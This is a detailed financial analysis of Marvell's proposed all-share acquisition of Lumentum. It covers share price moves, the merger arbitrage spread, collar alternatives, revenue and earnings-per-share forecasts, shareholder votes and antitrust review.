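An investor who owns 1% of Marvell today would own about 0.67% of the combined company. This dilution costs the investor money only if 0.67% of the combined company is worth less than 1% of Marvell would have been on its own. In the earlier calculation, which assumed no benefits from the merger, Marvell's shareholders lost 6.4%, or about $15 billion. They would receive only 67% of any value the merger added, so it would have to add about $22 billion for them to break even.

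### The share prices since 28 October

The table separates closing prices from prices during trading hours. In each row, the value of the offer is 4.5 times the Marvell price. The last column shows how far below the offer Lumentum's shares were trading, and starts on 2 November because nobody outside the talks knew the ratio before then.

| Date | Marvell | Lumentum | Value of the offer | Lumentum's discount |
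|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October, close | $251.65 | $913.95 | $1,132 | |
| 28 October, after hours | $228.31 | $1,040.00 | $1,027 | |
| 30 October, close | $196.40 | $840.70 | $884 | |
| 2 November, close | $171.41 | About $715 | $771 | About 7% |
| 4 November, close | $159.80 | $626.75 | $719 | 12.8% |
| 16 November, close | $145.36 | – | $654 | – |
| 18 November, afternoon | $143.35 | $550.22 | $645 | 14.7% |
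| 2 December, morning | $143.90 | – | $648 | – |
| 3 December, midday | $153.92 | – | $693 | – |

Reports of how far Marvell's shares fell on 2 November differ because they describe different times of day. Dina gives about 5% for morning trading, and Reuters reported more than 10%. *Marvell 's 22% Month Long Down Turn* (Sirois, 2026) reports a fall of nearly 13% over the whole day, which fits a close of $171.41. The Lumentum price for that day is less certain because it is based on the 15% fall reported in Optics & Photonics News, which may not be a closing figure.

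Marvell's shares later fell as low as $130.93, which Sirois dates to about three weeks after the announcement. At that price the offer was worth $589 per Lumentum share. Marvell's shares had recovered part of the loss by early December but were still volatile. Between the morning of 2 December and midday on the 3rd, the offer rose by $45 per share, or more than $4 billion in total.

EconoTimes reports that Marvell has lost $140 billion in market value. The fall since 28 October, from $251.65 to about $146 a share, accounts for only $93 billion on 877 million issued shares. EconoTimes probably measured from an earlier, higher share price.

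#### How much of the fall comes from the deal

Share prices in the hours after Bloomberg's report on 28 October give the clearest view of what investors thought of the deal, because other news had little time to affect the two shares differently. Marvell fell 9.3%, somewhat more than the 6.4% that the premium alone would explain, while Lumentum rose. Weighted by the ownership split, the two companies together lost about 2.7% of their value, or $9 billion, so most of Marvell's loss was a gain for Lumentum's shareholders. After-hours trading is thin, so these prices are only a rough guide, but they suggest that investors mildly disapproved of the deal.

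Investors also seem to have guessed the terms well. A Lumentum share was worth 3.63 Marvell shares at the close and 4.56 at the after-hours prices, very near the 4.5 that the companies announced five days later.

By the close on 30 October, Marvell's shares had fallen 22% in two days and Lumentum's 8%, cutting their combined value by about 18%, or $59 billion. A premium only moves value from one group of shareholders to the other, so it can't explain why both lost money. Either investors thought the merger would do serious harm, or they were also selling for other reasons.

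Marvell's fall in the following days certainly had other causes. From 30 October to 4 November, Marvell fell 18.6%. Lumentum's rival Coherent also fell 18.6%, while the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a fund that tracks chip companies, fell 11.2%, by Ehsan's figures. Ehsan concludes that Marvell fell more than the chip sell-off explains. The comparison with the fund supports this, but Coherent's equal fall suggests that investors were selling optical companies generally.

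The 7% drop on 16 November also looks mostly unrelated to the deal. Moadel notes that chip shares fell widely that day ahead of Nvidia's results, and Marvell fell with them even though it had just announced a partnership on memory technology. On 2 December, by contrast, Moadel reports that Marvell and Lumentum each fell 6% while Nvidia fell only 1%. Marvell had published its results the evening before, and analysts were questioning its targets for the combined company.

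Over longer periods, Marvell's and Coherent's shares did diverge. In the month to 18 November, Marvell fell 37% and Lumentum 33%, but Coherent fell only 9%, according to *Lumentum Is Down 33% in a Month* (Moadel, 2026). By early December, Coherent was up 26% over the month, while Lumentum was down 14% and Marvell 22%. Demand for AI optics had evidently not collapsed, and Lumentum had just reported record results.

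The comparison with Coherent is the best evidence that the deal has hurt both companies' shares, but it is imperfect. Coherent could gain customers who don't want to depend on Marvell, so some of its rise may be a result of the merger. Shares in optical companies also vary a great deal. Applied Optoelectronics, which isn't part of the merger, fell 47% in the month to 18 November after announcing a sale of new shares. The deal probably explains a large part of Marvell's fall, but we can't calculate a precise figure from share prices.

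### Why Lumentum trades below the offer

If the deal were certain to close tomorrow, a Lumentum share would cost almost exactly as much as 4.5 Marvell shares. On 18 November, a Lumentum share cost $550.22, about $95 less than the offer's value of $645.

Specialist investors called merger arbitrageurs try to earn this gap. On 18 November, an arbitrageur could have bought a Lumentum share for $550.22, then borrowed 4.5 Marvell shares and sold them for $645. If the merger closes, the Lumentum share is exchanged for 4.5 Marvell shares, which the arbitrageur returns to the lender. The arbitrageur keeps the difference of about $95, less costs, whatever happens to Marvell's price.

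Doubt about Marvell's shares is a common but weak explanation for why Lumentum trades below the value of the offer. Ehsan suggests that the gap reflects doubt about the deal, doubt about Marvell's shares, or both. But investors who expect Marvell's shares to fall can sell them now, which lowers the value of the offer along with Lumentum's price. Pessimism about Marvell therefore explains why the offer is worth less than $1,132, but not the gap.

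The gap has three more likely causes:

- **Time.** The companies were then expecting to close in the first half of 2028. A gain of $95 on $550 is 17%, but spread over about 16 months it is roughly 12% a year. Part of that is ordinary interest on the money tied up.
- **The cost and scale of the trade.** Arbitrageurs pay to borrow Marvell shares. To hedge every issued Lumentum share, they would have to borrow about 407 million of them, nearly half of all the shares Marvell has issued. There may not be enough arbitrage money to close the gap. Their selling may also have pushed Marvell's price down further.
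- **The risk that the deal fails.** Arbitrageurs would then own Lumentum shares without an offer behind them, and would have to buy back Marvell shares that might jump in relief. They could lose on both sides.

Investors often try to turn such a gap into a probability. If F is what a Lumentum share would be worth without the deal, then today's price should lie between F and the offer, and closer to the offer the more likely the deal is. At an assumed interest rate of 5% a year, $645 in early 2028 was worth about $603 on 18 November, so

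Probability of closing = (550 − F) ÷ (603 − F)

The implied probability that the deal closes is 82% if F is $300, 74% if F is $400, and 49% if F is $500. Nobody can observe F, so market prices alone can't show whether the deal is fairly safe or has only about even odds of closing.

The problem is even worse for this deal because F could be higher than the offer. Lumentum traded at $824.13 on 16 October. If it had then fallen 9%, as Coherent did, it would have traded at $750 on 18 November, well above both its actual price and the offer. The formula would then give a probability above 100%, which is impossible. Coherent's share price is only a crude guide to what Lumentum's would have been, but it shows why the method fails here. The method works when a deal lifts the target's shares far above what they would otherwise be worth, and it is no longer clear that this deal does.

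The gap shows that investors want to be paid for waiting and for some risk that the deal fails. It grew from about 7% to nearly 15% in the first two and a half weeks, which suggests that they became less comfortable, though the 7% figure is rough. Marvell removed one reason for the gap when it brought its target for closing forward to the end of 2027, since a shorter wait makes the same $95 more attractive.

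### Fixed ratio, fixed value and collar

Companies that pay in shares can divide the risk of price changes in several ways. This deal uses a fixed ratio, so Lumentum's shareholders know how many Marvell shares they will get but not what those shares will be worth. In a fixed-value deal, the seller's shareholders know the dollar amount they will get, and the number of shares depends on the buyer's share price. One common form of collar combines the two methods by fixing the value while the buyer's share price stays within an agreed range and fixing the number of shares when the price moves outside it.

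The table applies all three to this deal. The collar is hypothetical and keeps the value at $1,132 per Lumentum share as long as Marvell's price stays within 10% of $251.65. Within that range, Lumentum's shareholders would receive between 4.09 and 5.00 Marvell shares for each share they own. The percentages show how much of the combined company they would own, based on the fully diluted share counts above.

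| Marvell's price | Fixed ratio of 4.5 (actual) | Fixed value of $1,132 | Collar of 10% either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,350, 33% | 3.77 shares, 29% | $1,227, 31% |
| $251.65 | $1,132, 33% | 4.50 shares, 33% | $1,132, 33% |
| $200 | $900, 33% | 5.66 shares, 38% | $1,000, 35% |
| $146 | $657, 33% | 7.76 shares, 46% | $730, 35% |

A fixed value would have fully protected Lumentum's shareholders but severely diluted Marvell's. At early December's price, Marvell would have to issue about 795 million shares instead of 461 million. If its shares fell to $124, Lumentum's shareholders would own half of the combined company. In November, Marvell's shares came within about 5% of that price. Few boards would readily accept that risk when buying a company more than a third the size of their own, especially since each new share would put more pressure on the price.

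The fixed ratio protects Marvell's shareholders from that kind of dilution, but Marvell would still have to issue 4.5 shares for each Lumentum share if Lumentum's business got worse before the closing. Lumentum's shareholders bear the risk that Marvell's shares fall. Moadel reports that B. Riley, a US investment bank, told clients that Lumentum's value now depends on how Marvell's shares trade. Lumentum's shareholders can hedge by selling Marvell shares, but most ordinary investors won't.

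A moderate collar would have only partly protected Lumentum's shareholders. Marvell's share price would have fallen below the collar's range within two days, and Lumentum's shareholders would now be getting $730 a share instead of $657. Some contracts go further and let the seller cancel if the buyer's shares fall below a set level.

Marvell's contract with Lumentum has no collar or other price protection, according to Ehsan, and the ratio adjusts only if the number or type of shares changes. If Marvell split each of its shares in two, for example, Lumentum's shareholders would get nine Marvell shares for each of their shares instead of 4.5. The value of the payment has no upper or lower limit. If Marvell's shares rose above $251.65 before the closing, Lumentum's shareholders would receive more than $1,132 per share, and Marvell could not reduce the ratio.

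## The revenue, savings and profit forecasts

Because the exchange ratio is fixed, each group of shareholders' gains or losses depend on the two companies' future earnings. The table shows each company's latest quarterly results. Marvell's figures come from 金融界, and Lumentum's from SmartArena.sk's *Lumentum v prvom fiškálnom štvrťroku viac než zdvojnásobil tržby* (2026), 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) and 金融界's report of the November call. GAAP refers to the standard US accounting rules.

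| | Marvell | Lumentum |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | 31 October 2026 | Late September 2026 |
| Revenue | $3.155 billion | $1.263 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 52% | 136.5% |
| Gross margin, non-GAAP | 58.4% | 53.2% |
| Operating margin, non-GAAP | 37.5% | 42.3% |
| Net profit, GAAP | $693 million | $360 million |
| Net profit, non-GAAP | $1,025 million | $461 million |
| Earnings per share, non-GAAP | $1.11 | $4.57 |
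| Revenue outlook for the next quarter | $3.9 billion, plus or minus 5% | $1.575–1.625 billion |

All of Marvell's growth came from data centres. Its other businesses, such as chips for office networks, telecoms and cars, shrank by 9% to $505 million. Its non-GAAP gross margin fell from 59.7% a year earlier, but its operating margin rose because overheads grew more slowly than sales.

Lumentum beat analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit, helped by demand for pump lasers and optical circuit switches. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the $5 billion order announced that day comes with purchase commitments. Lumentum has reportedly sold all the lasers it can make until early 2029, so it can't grow much faster without new production lines.

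Marvell has raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2028, which starts around February 2027, twice in about six months. In May it expected $16.5 billion, according to Dolphin Research's *MRVL (Trans)* (2026). It raised that to $20 billion at its investor day on 6 October, and to more than $22 billion on 1 December. Fiscal 2027 revenue should be about $12.2 billion, so the newest forecast means growth of 80%. Murphy expects the custom chip business to more than double, Moadel reports.

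On the November call, Marvell's finance chief, Dan Durn, multiplied one quarter's revenue by four to show the size of the combined business. He got $17.7 billion a year, with a non-GAAP operating margin of 39%. The same calculation using both companies' latest outlooks for the next quarter gives about $22 billion.

### Cost savings and earnings per share

Marvell and Lumentum promised that combining would save more than $1 billion a year. They also said that in its first year the deal would raise Marvell's non-GAAP earnings per share above what they would have been without it.

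The $1 billion is a "run-rate" figure, the yearly pace that the savings should eventually reach, so the first year's savings could be much smaller. Durn expects most of the savings to come from production costs. At the latest quarter's pace, the two companies spend about $7.6 billion a year on production, so $1 billion would be a cut of 13%. That would be ambitious today, but it gets easier as the companies grow. At the sales Marvell forecasts for fiscal 2031 and today's gross margins, $1 billion would be only about 2% of production costs.

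A purchase paid for in shares is accretive, meaning it raises the buyer's earnings per share, if each new share brings in more profit than each existing share already earns. For example, a buyer with 100 shares and $100 of profit earns $1.00 a share. Buying a company that adds $50 of profit raises that figure only if the buyer issues fewer than 50 new shares.

| What the buyer does | Combined profit | Shares | Earnings per share |
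|---|---|---|---|
| Issues 40 shares | $150 | 140 | $1.07 |
| Issues 60 shares | $150 | 160 | $0.94 |
| Issues 60 shares and saves $15 | $165 | 160 | $1.03 |

If the buyer issues 40 new shares, it gains $1.25 of profit for each one, more than the $1.00 that each old share earned, so average profit per share rises. If it issues 60, it gains only $0.83 for each, and the average falls unless savings make up the difference.

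Marvell would issue about 461 million shares for Lumentum, which earned $461 million last quarter. Each new share would therefore bring $1.00 of quarterly profit, while each existing Marvell share earned $1.11. Marvell's non-GAAP figure covers about 923 million shares, so the combined company would have earned

($1,025 million + $461 million) ÷ (923 million + 461 million) = $1.07 a share

This is 3% less than Marvell earned alone. Three months of the full promised savings would add about $223 million after tax, at the 11% rate Marvell uses in its non-GAAP results. That would raise the figure to $1.23, or 11% more than Marvell earned alone. Savings of only about $225 million a year would be enough to match what Marvell earned alone.

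The first-year promise therefore looks achievable if Lumentum's profits keep pace with Marvell's, which isn't guaranteed. Marvell expects to earn about $1.47 a share in its next quarter. To match that at the 4.5 ratio, Lumentum would have to earn about $6.60 a share, up from $4.57.

Marvell's share price doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation, so its fall since October hasn't made the deal any more or less accretive.

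Higher earnings per share also don't prove that Marvell is paying a sensible price. At October's prices, the merger had to create about $22 billion of value for Marvell's shareholders to break even. Savings of $1 billion a year are worth $890 million after tax, so for savings alone to cover the $22 billion, investors would have to value each dollar of yearly after-tax savings at about $25. Investors normally pay less than that for savings that don't grow, so cost savings would probably cover only part of the premium, and extra sales would have to cover the rest.

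### What the non-GAAP figures leave out

The main costs that Marvell's non-GAAP profit leaves out are shares given to staff, the gradual write-off of technology and customer relationships bought in takeovers, the costs of doing deals, and restructuring. Last quarter, GAAP profit was 32% lower than non-GAAP profit at Marvell and 22% lower at Lumentum. For the next quarter, Marvell forecasts non-GAAP earnings of $1.38 to $1.56 a share and GAAP earnings of $0.80 to $0.98, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026).

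There is a reasonable case for leaving out some of these costs. Writing off purchased technology uses no cash, and a deal's legal and banking fees don't recur every year, although Marvell buys companies often enough that it incurs deal costs repeatedly.

Staff shares are harder to dismiss because they are part of what Marvell pays its engineers and they dilute existing shareholders. Marvell bought back $200 million of its own shares last quarter, partly to limit this dilution, according to Dolphin Research's summary of the May earnings call. The number of shares has still risen slightly since then.

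The merger would widen the gap between Marvell's GAAP and non-GAAP profit. At $146 a share, Marvell's payment would be worth about $67 billion. If, for illustration, accountants assigned $20 billion of that to technology and customer relationships that last ten years, Marvell would write off $2 billion a year, or about $1.45 for each share of the combined company. This cost would reduce GAAP earnings but not non-GAAP earnings, so the deal could raise non-GAAP earnings per share, as Marvell has promised, and still lower GAAP earnings per share.

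### The $550 billion market

The $550 billion is the combined company's total addressable market, meaning all that customers might spend on the kinds of products it sells, from any supplier. The joint statement gives no year for the figure, but 金融界 reports that Murphy told analysts it refers to 2030. About $60 billion of it is new and comes mainly from near-packaged and co-packaged optics.

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, said that Marvell was paying a price about equal to the size of Lumentum's 2030 market, which puts that market at around $115 billion. If the $60 billion comes on top of both companies' existing markets, and those markets don't overlap, Marvell's existing market makes up the remaining $375 billion or so. By this estimate, Marvell could pursue more than two-thirds of the total market without buying Lumentum.

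The new $60 billion market barely exists yet. Murphy told investors in December that Marvell's revenue from optical scale-up links could exceed an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of fiscal 2028 and reach several billion dollars in fiscal 2029, according to EconoTimes. Lumentum expected in August that near-packaged optics would reach the market in 2027 or 2028, 鲍 reports. Those dates make a large market by 2030 possible, but nobody can estimate its size from past sales.

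### The fiscal 2031 projection

In an updated presentation on the deal, published in early December, Marvell forecast that the two companies' combined non-GAAP revenue would be $115 billion in fiscal 2031. By coincidence, this matches the enterprise value that the companies put on Lumentum in November.

EconoTimes gives the breakdown as $79 billion from Marvell, $25 billion from Lumentum and $11 billion from revenue synergies, which are extra sales that neither company would make alone. Marvell bases the $11 billion on the assumption that the combined company will win a larger share of its market.

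Marvell has an interest in these numbers being high because it published them while asking shareholders to approve the deal. In the Form S-4, which includes the joint proxy statement for the vote, Marvell states that its synergy estimates are not public guidance or targets. This disclaimer covers only the synergies, not the other $104 billion.

The next table shows how fast sales would have to grow. Marvell's starting point is its fiscal 2027 revenue, including its outlook for the final quarter. Lumentum's is its revenue over the four quarters closest to that period, based on the midpoint of its outlook and earlier results reported by Semiconductor Today.

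| | Starting point | Fiscal 2031 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell | $12.2 billion | $79 billion | 59% |
| Lumentum | $4.7 billion | $25 billion | 52% |
| Both, without synergies | $16.9 billion | $104 billion | 58% |
| Both, with synergies | $16.9 billion | $115 billion | 62% |

Starting from Durn's $17.7 billion instead gives growth of about 60% a year, so the choice of base matters little. Marvell would have to average more than last quarter's 52% growth for four years. If it reaches $22 billion in fiscal 2028, it would still need to grow 53% a year for the three years after that.

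Growth this fast is rare, but Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in fiscal 2023 to $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025. Marvell has also raised its fiscal 2028 forecast repeatedly, which suggests that it has been too cautious about the near future. The increases are weaker evidence about 2030, because Marvell can see its orders for next year but not for four years from now.

The forecast depends mainly on Marvell's existing business. Nearly half of the forecast $79 billion would come from products that connect chips and machines, for which Marvell has a target of $37.5 billion and yearly growth of 60% to 70% from fiscal 2026. According to 金融界, Murphy told Tore Svanberg of the investment bank Stifel that the merger had not changed this target, and that Lumentum's view of the market gave Marvell "third-party validation" of it. As a laser supplier, Lumentum sees the market from a different position,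 but it sells to many of the same customers. If those customers are planning to build too much, both companies will be too optimistic.

#### The share of the market

Marvell's fiscal 2031 covers almost the same months as calendar 2030, so it is fair to compare the projection with the $550 billion market. Revenue of $115 billion would be 21% of that market, or 19% without the $11 billion from synergies.

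The $11 billion in extra sales equals 18% of the new $60 billion market for near-packaged and co-packaged optics. If the extra sales come mainly from that market, the combined company would have to win nearly that share on top of what the two companies would have sold there separately. It would have to do so within about three years of closing, when its first jointly designed products might only just be on sale.

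### The $35 earnings target

Marvell also expects the combined company to earn more than $35 a share in fiscal 2031, on a non-GAAP basis, compared with more than $30 for Marvell without the deal, according to 金融界. Both figures are minimums, so the deal could add more or less than $5 a share.

The revenue forecast allows a rough check of how the merger could raise earnings that much. The next table assumes that Marvell would earn exactly $30 a share on its own, Lumentum keeps its latest operating margin of 42.3%, the tax rate stays at 11%, and the number of shares changes only by those issued for Lumentum.

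| Case | Earnings per share in fiscal 2031 |
|---|---|
| Marvell alone | $30.0 |
| With Lumentum's $25 billion of sales and $1 billion of cost savings | $27.4 |
| With another $11 billion of sales, also at a 42.3% margin | $30.4 |
| Marvell's target for the combined company | Over $35 |

On these assumptions, the merger would lower Marvell's fiscal 2031 earnings per share without the revenue synergies and raise them only slightly with the full $11 billion. To earn $35 a share, Marvell would need an operating margin of about 62% on the $36 billion of sales that the merger adds. A 50% margin on those sales would produce earnings of about $32 a share.

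Marvell may expect the merger to make its own products more profitable too, or it may plan large buybacks. Earning $35 a share would require a company-wide operating margin of about 47%, compared with 39% now. That is high but possible for a leading chip company. Still, the published figures show that the long-term case depends heavily on extra sales and higher margins, which are much harder to predict than the cost savings.

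### What Lumentum contributes

Marvell's forecasts are also relevant to whether Lumentum's shareholders are getting too much. The shareholders would own 33% of the combined company, and the table compares that share with what Lumentum would contribute.

| Measure | Lumentum's part of the total |
|---|---|
| Revenue, latest quarter | 29% |
| Non-GAAP net profit, latest quarter | 31% |
| GAAP net profit, latest quarter | 34% |
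| Forecast revenue in fiscal 2031, before synergies | 24% |

The 33% figure looks about right based on today's profits, but generous based on Marvell's own forecast, because Marvell expects its existing business to grow faster than Lumentum's. Either Lumentum's sales would have to be much more profitable than Marvell's, or Marvell is paying for something beyond those sales, such as the $11 billion of synergies or a secure supply of lasers.

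The forecast of $79 billion in revenue for Marvell could also be too optimistic. If Marvell reached only $50 billion and Lumentum still reached $25 billion, Lumentum would contribute a third of the combined revenue. The deal would then look fair to Marvell's shareholders, but only because Marvell's own revenue had fallen short of the forecast.

### The analysts' arguments

Several analysts on the November call, including Timothy Arcuri of UBS and Tom O'Malley of Barclays, asked why Marvell was buying now, when optical parts were scarce and Lumentum's shares were expensive. Arya asked how Marvell could be sure it wasn't buying at the top of a shortage. He said the price was about equal to Lumentum's 2030 market, while Marvell's own market value was less than half of its 2030 market.

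Arya's comparison has merit but probably overstates the difference. The $115 billion price is based on Marvell's share price on 28 October, before the shares fell. If Marvell's own 2030 market is about $375 billion, the company's value that day was nearly 60% of that figure and dropped below half only afterwards. At 28 October prices, Marvell was paying about 1.7 times as much for each dollar of Lumentum's future market as investors were paying for each dollar of Marvell's.

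Murphy replied that the shortage was not the reason for the deal, and cited the shift to optical scale-up and Inphi's growth. Hurlston argued that Lumentum was growing quickly and that the two companies could do far more in scale-up and scale-in together than separately.

These replies explain why Marvell wants Lumentum's technology but don't fully answer the question about price. Lumentum's gross margin has risen further during the shortage, to 53.2%. If laser supply catches up with demand by the time the deal closes, some of that profit could disappear even if sales of optical links keep growing. The purchase commitments in Lumentum's newest order reduce this risk.

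Simon Leopold of the investment bank Raymond James asked how the deal fitted with the plan Marvell had presented less than a month earlier for its future as an independent company. Durn answered that the plan was unchanged, including its goal of about $80 billion in revenue, and that everything from the merger would be in addition to it. This is reassuring about Marvell's existing business, but it makes the merger harder to justify as a necessity, since Marvell was already promising rapid growth without it.

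Axel Rudolph, chief technical analyst at the trading firm IG, called the deal an enormous gamble and thought investors were right to ask whether Marvell was overpaying. The news service BlockBeats argued that investors accepted the move towards optical links but disliked the long wait, the payment in shares and the price of about 33 times core profit. At early December's prices, the multiple is about 19 on the same profit estimate. The shares Marvell is paying with have also become cheaper, so the lower multiple doesn't make the deal a bargain for its shareholders.

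#### Price targets after the December results

The results on 1 December led analysts to cut their price targets, which are estimates of what a share should be worth, usually a year ahead. Marvell's shares traded at about $144 to $154 over the next two days.

| Bank | Target for Marvell | View |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | $250, cut from $450 | Still recommends buying the shares |
| KeyBanc | $350, after a cut | The highest target that Sirois found |
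| Wells Fargo | $220 | Cites spending on AI infrastructure and possible benefits from Marvell's acquisitions |
| Bank of America | Not reported | Arya calls the targets tied to Lumentum "too aggressive" |

The average target was $285.94, according to Sirois, about 86% above the share price at the time, so most analysts still think the shares are undervalued. But the targets vary widely and are imprecise, as Jefferies cut its own by 44% in a single revision.

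Sirois also counts 26 increases and one cut over 30 days in analysts' estimates of Marvell's fiscal 2028 earnings. Rising profit estimates and falling price targets suggest that analysts now value each dollar of Marvell's profit less, perhaps because of the merger's risks or the wider fall in chip shares. The higher estimates are evidence for the strength of Marvell's existing business but not for the purchase, because Lumentum would add at most about a month of profit to fiscal 2028 even if the deal closes on Marvell's new schedule. That fiscal year ends around January 2028.

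Investors seem much more doubtful than the banks about the long-term forecasts. At $146, Marvell's shares trade at less than five times the $30 a share that the company expects to earn on its own in fiscal 2031. If investors want a return of 12% a year and expect the shares to trade at 20 times earnings in four years, that price implies earnings of about $11.50 a share, roughly a third of the $35 target for the combined company. Different assumptions would change that figure, but only very pessimistic ones would make today's price consistent with even $30.

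## Shareholder votes, competition reviews and termination fees

Marvell and Lumentum cannot complete the merger until shareholders of both companies approve it and competition authorities in several countries clear it. On 5 December 2026, EconoTimes described these as the next steps. The table lists the stages in order, though the votes and reviews can run at the same time.

| Step | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
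|---|---|---|
| Registration of the new shares (Form S-4) | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Marvell has filed the form |
| Lumentum's vote | Holders of a majority of all votes | Still to come |
| Marvell's vote | A majority of the votes cast | Still to come |
| US merger review | Federal Trade Commission or Justice Department | Still to come |
| Reviews abroad | China's market regulator and others | Still to come |
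| Closing | The companies, once all conditions are met | Marvell's target is the end of 2027 |

Marvell's 2020 purchase of Inphi also required approval from both companies' shareholders and the expiry of a US waiting period, according to a filing titled *Entry Into a Material Definitive Agreement*. Marvell closed that deal in less than six months. It is allowing more than twice as long for Lumentum, probably because it expects slow reviews, especially in China.

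### The registration statement and the two votes

Marvell has to register the roughly 461 million shares it plans to issue. It does this on Form S-4, which shareholders also read before they vote. SEC staff check whether the form includes the information shareholders need, but leave shareholders to judge whether the price is fair. The staff usually send their first comments in about a month. The companies then amend the form. Once the SEC declares it effective, they send it to shareholders and hold the two meetings a month or more later.

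In a comparable deal, the design-software company Synopsys agreed to buy Ansys in January 2024, and Ansys's shareholders voted that May. At the same pace, Marvell and Lumentum would hold their votes in spring 2027, long before the competition reviews are likely to finish.

The two shareholder votes have different thresholds. Lumentum is a Delaware company, and Delaware law requires holders of a majority of all outstanding votes to approve its sale. Lumentum has about 90.5 million ordinary shares, and Nvidia's preferred shares add 2.9 million votes, so the merger needs about 46.7 million votes in favor. Not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 80% of the votes take part, more than 62.5% of the votes cast must be in favor.

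Nasdaq, where Marvell's shares are listed, requires a company to get shareholder approval before it issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones to buy another company. Marvell would issue about half as many shares as it has now, so it needs a vote. Approval requires only a majority of the votes cast, so not voting doesn't count against the deal.

Marvell may also need its shareholders to raise the limit on how many shares it can issue. The limit was 1.25 billion ordinary shares, according to its fiscal 2025 accounts. Marvell has already issued 877 million and would need another 407 million to replace Lumentum's issued shares, for a total of 1.28 billion. Unless Marvell has raised the limit since then, the merger can't go ahead without an increase.

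Ordinary Lumentum shareholders who are outvoted can sell before the closing or accept Marvell's shares. In some mergers, Delaware law lets dissenting shareholders ask a court to set a fair cash price for their shares, but generally not when they exchange one listed share for another, as they would here.

### Unhappy shareholders

On 19 November, Hurlston told the television host Jim Cramer that "shareholders are not happy" with the merger (Ehsan, 2026, *Lumentum’s CEO Admits “Shareholders Are Not Happy” About the Marvell Deal*). He called the previous couple of weeks tough and said both companies had work to do with their investors. Lumentum's shares had closed that day 41% below their price before news of the talks, and Marvell's 45% below theirs.

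Hurlston defended the deal by saying that both companies were reporting very strong results, that demand at Lumentum had not slowed, and that the two would be stronger together than apart. The first two points are well supported, but they are also reasons for a Lumentum shareholder to prefer independence. The third is disputed and depends on the forecasts for extra sales and higher margins.

Ehsan also named three events that he thought could restore confidence: Marvell's December results, the Form S-4 and Lumentum's next quarterly results. The December results did not help much, since both companies' shares fell the next day. The S-4 may matter more to the vote, because these filings usually describe how the two sides negotiated, what each management expected its company to earn, and why the banks considered the price fair.

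No investor appears to have publicly said it will vote against the merger. That is weak evidence of support, since the votes are months away and many unhappy shareholders have probably just sold. Marvell's shareholders have a separate complaint about dilution. Moadel asked in mid-November whether the deal was still worth that risk.

#### Who is likely to vote yes

Merger arbitrageurs who bought Lumentum shares in November will almost certainly support the deal. They also sell borrowed Marvell shares, and the combined trade makes money only if the deal closes. The more Lumentum shares they own on the record date, which determines who can vote, the easier it will be to win shareholder approval.

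Index funds also have less reason to object to the price than other shareholders. A fund that owns 5% of Marvell and 5% of Lumentum will own 5% of the combined company whatever the exchange ratio is. A higher ratio only moves value from its Marvell shares to its Lumentum shares. Such a fund should care mainly whether the merger makes the two businesses more valuable. Firms that advise large investors on how to vote, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, will probably influence these funds.

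The strongest opposition will probably come from investors who own only one of the companies. Lumentum investors could try to force a higher price, as investors in the Dutch chip maker NXP did after Qualcomm agreed to buy it for $110 a share. The hedge fund Elliott and others refused to sell at that price, and Qualcomm raised its offer to $127.50 in February 2018.

Lumentum's shareholders would find this harder. Qualcomm was paying cash and could borrow more, but Marvell would have to issue more shares, which would increase the dilution that its own shareholders already dislike. At a Marvell share price of $146, the company would have to offer 6.26 shares for each Lumentum share, instead of 4.5, to match Lumentum's unaffected price of $913.95. Lumentum's shareholders would then own about 41% of the combined company. Marvell could offer less than that, but its shareholders would also have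 to approve any increase.

### The US review

Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days. One of the two agencies reviews the merger and, if it has concerns, sends a "second request", a demand for internal documents and data that often takes months to answer. After both companies have complied, they must wait another 30 days. A full investigation commonly lasts about a year.

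To block the merger, the agency has to persuade a court that the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", the test in the Clayton Act. If it decides not to sue, the companies have one year to close before they must file again. They could miss that deadline if the US review finished early in 2027 and another country's review continued into 2028.

#### Would the merged company hold back lasers?

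Most of this merger is vertical, meaning that one company's parts go into the same product as the other's, or into products that compete with that product. The companies compete directly in only a few areas, such as coherent modules. In a vertical case, competition authorities ask whether the merged company could harm its rivals by refusing to sell them a part they need or by raising its price, and then whether doing so would be profitable.

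In the short term, the merged company seems clearly able to hurt rival module makers by withholding lasers, because Lumentum is the leading supplier of these lasers, supplies are tight, and a module maker needs months to test a replacement. Whether withholding them would be profitable depends on profit margins and on where the rivals' customers would go. Suppose the merged company earns $40 on the lasers in each module a rival builds and $100 on each complete module of its own. If it withholds lasers for ten rival modules, it loses $400, so it comes out ahead only if buyers replace more than four of the ten with its own modules.

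Now suppose the rival also uses Marvell's DSP, which earns Marvell another $30 per module. Withholding the lasers then costs Marvell $700, so more than seven of the ten buyers would have to switch to make it profitable. These profits are invented, but investigators do similar calculations with the companies' own figures. The result suggests they should worry most about module makers that use Lumentum's lasers with another company's DSP.

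The calculation assumes that the withheld lasers go unsold, which wouldn't happen in a severe shortage. An authority reviewing the deal in 2027 therefore has to judge whether the shortage will last for years after closing. If it relies on market conditions from late 2026, it could demand remedies for a problem that will soon disappear.

Marvell could also bundle its products by offering a discount on DSPs to customers who buy its lasers. A smaller DSP maker such as Credo, which has no comparable laser business, could not match the offer. The discount might benefit buyers at first but leave them with fewer DSP suppliers later.

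One argument for the merger is that a company that makes both parts can sometimes sell the pair for less than two separate companies would, because it adds one profit margin instead of two. The merger could also create a stronger competitor to Broadcom. The authority would want evidence that customers would receive some of these gains.

#### Remedies

When two companies' products compete directly, authorities usually want them to sell one of the overlapping businesses. Marvell could sell one of the two lines of coherent modules. It could also sell Cloud Light, which would remove much of its reason to favour its own transceivers for use inside data centres. Selling Cloud Light would be a bigger sacrifice, because the companies want to offer customers complete links.

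For the lasers themselves, a supply guarantee is more likely, since selling the laser factories would defeat the purpose of the merger. Marvell might have to honour existing contracts, offer lasers and DSPs separately, and supply rivals on fair terms for several years. It might also have to keep customers' information from its own module designers, with an independent monitor checking compliance.

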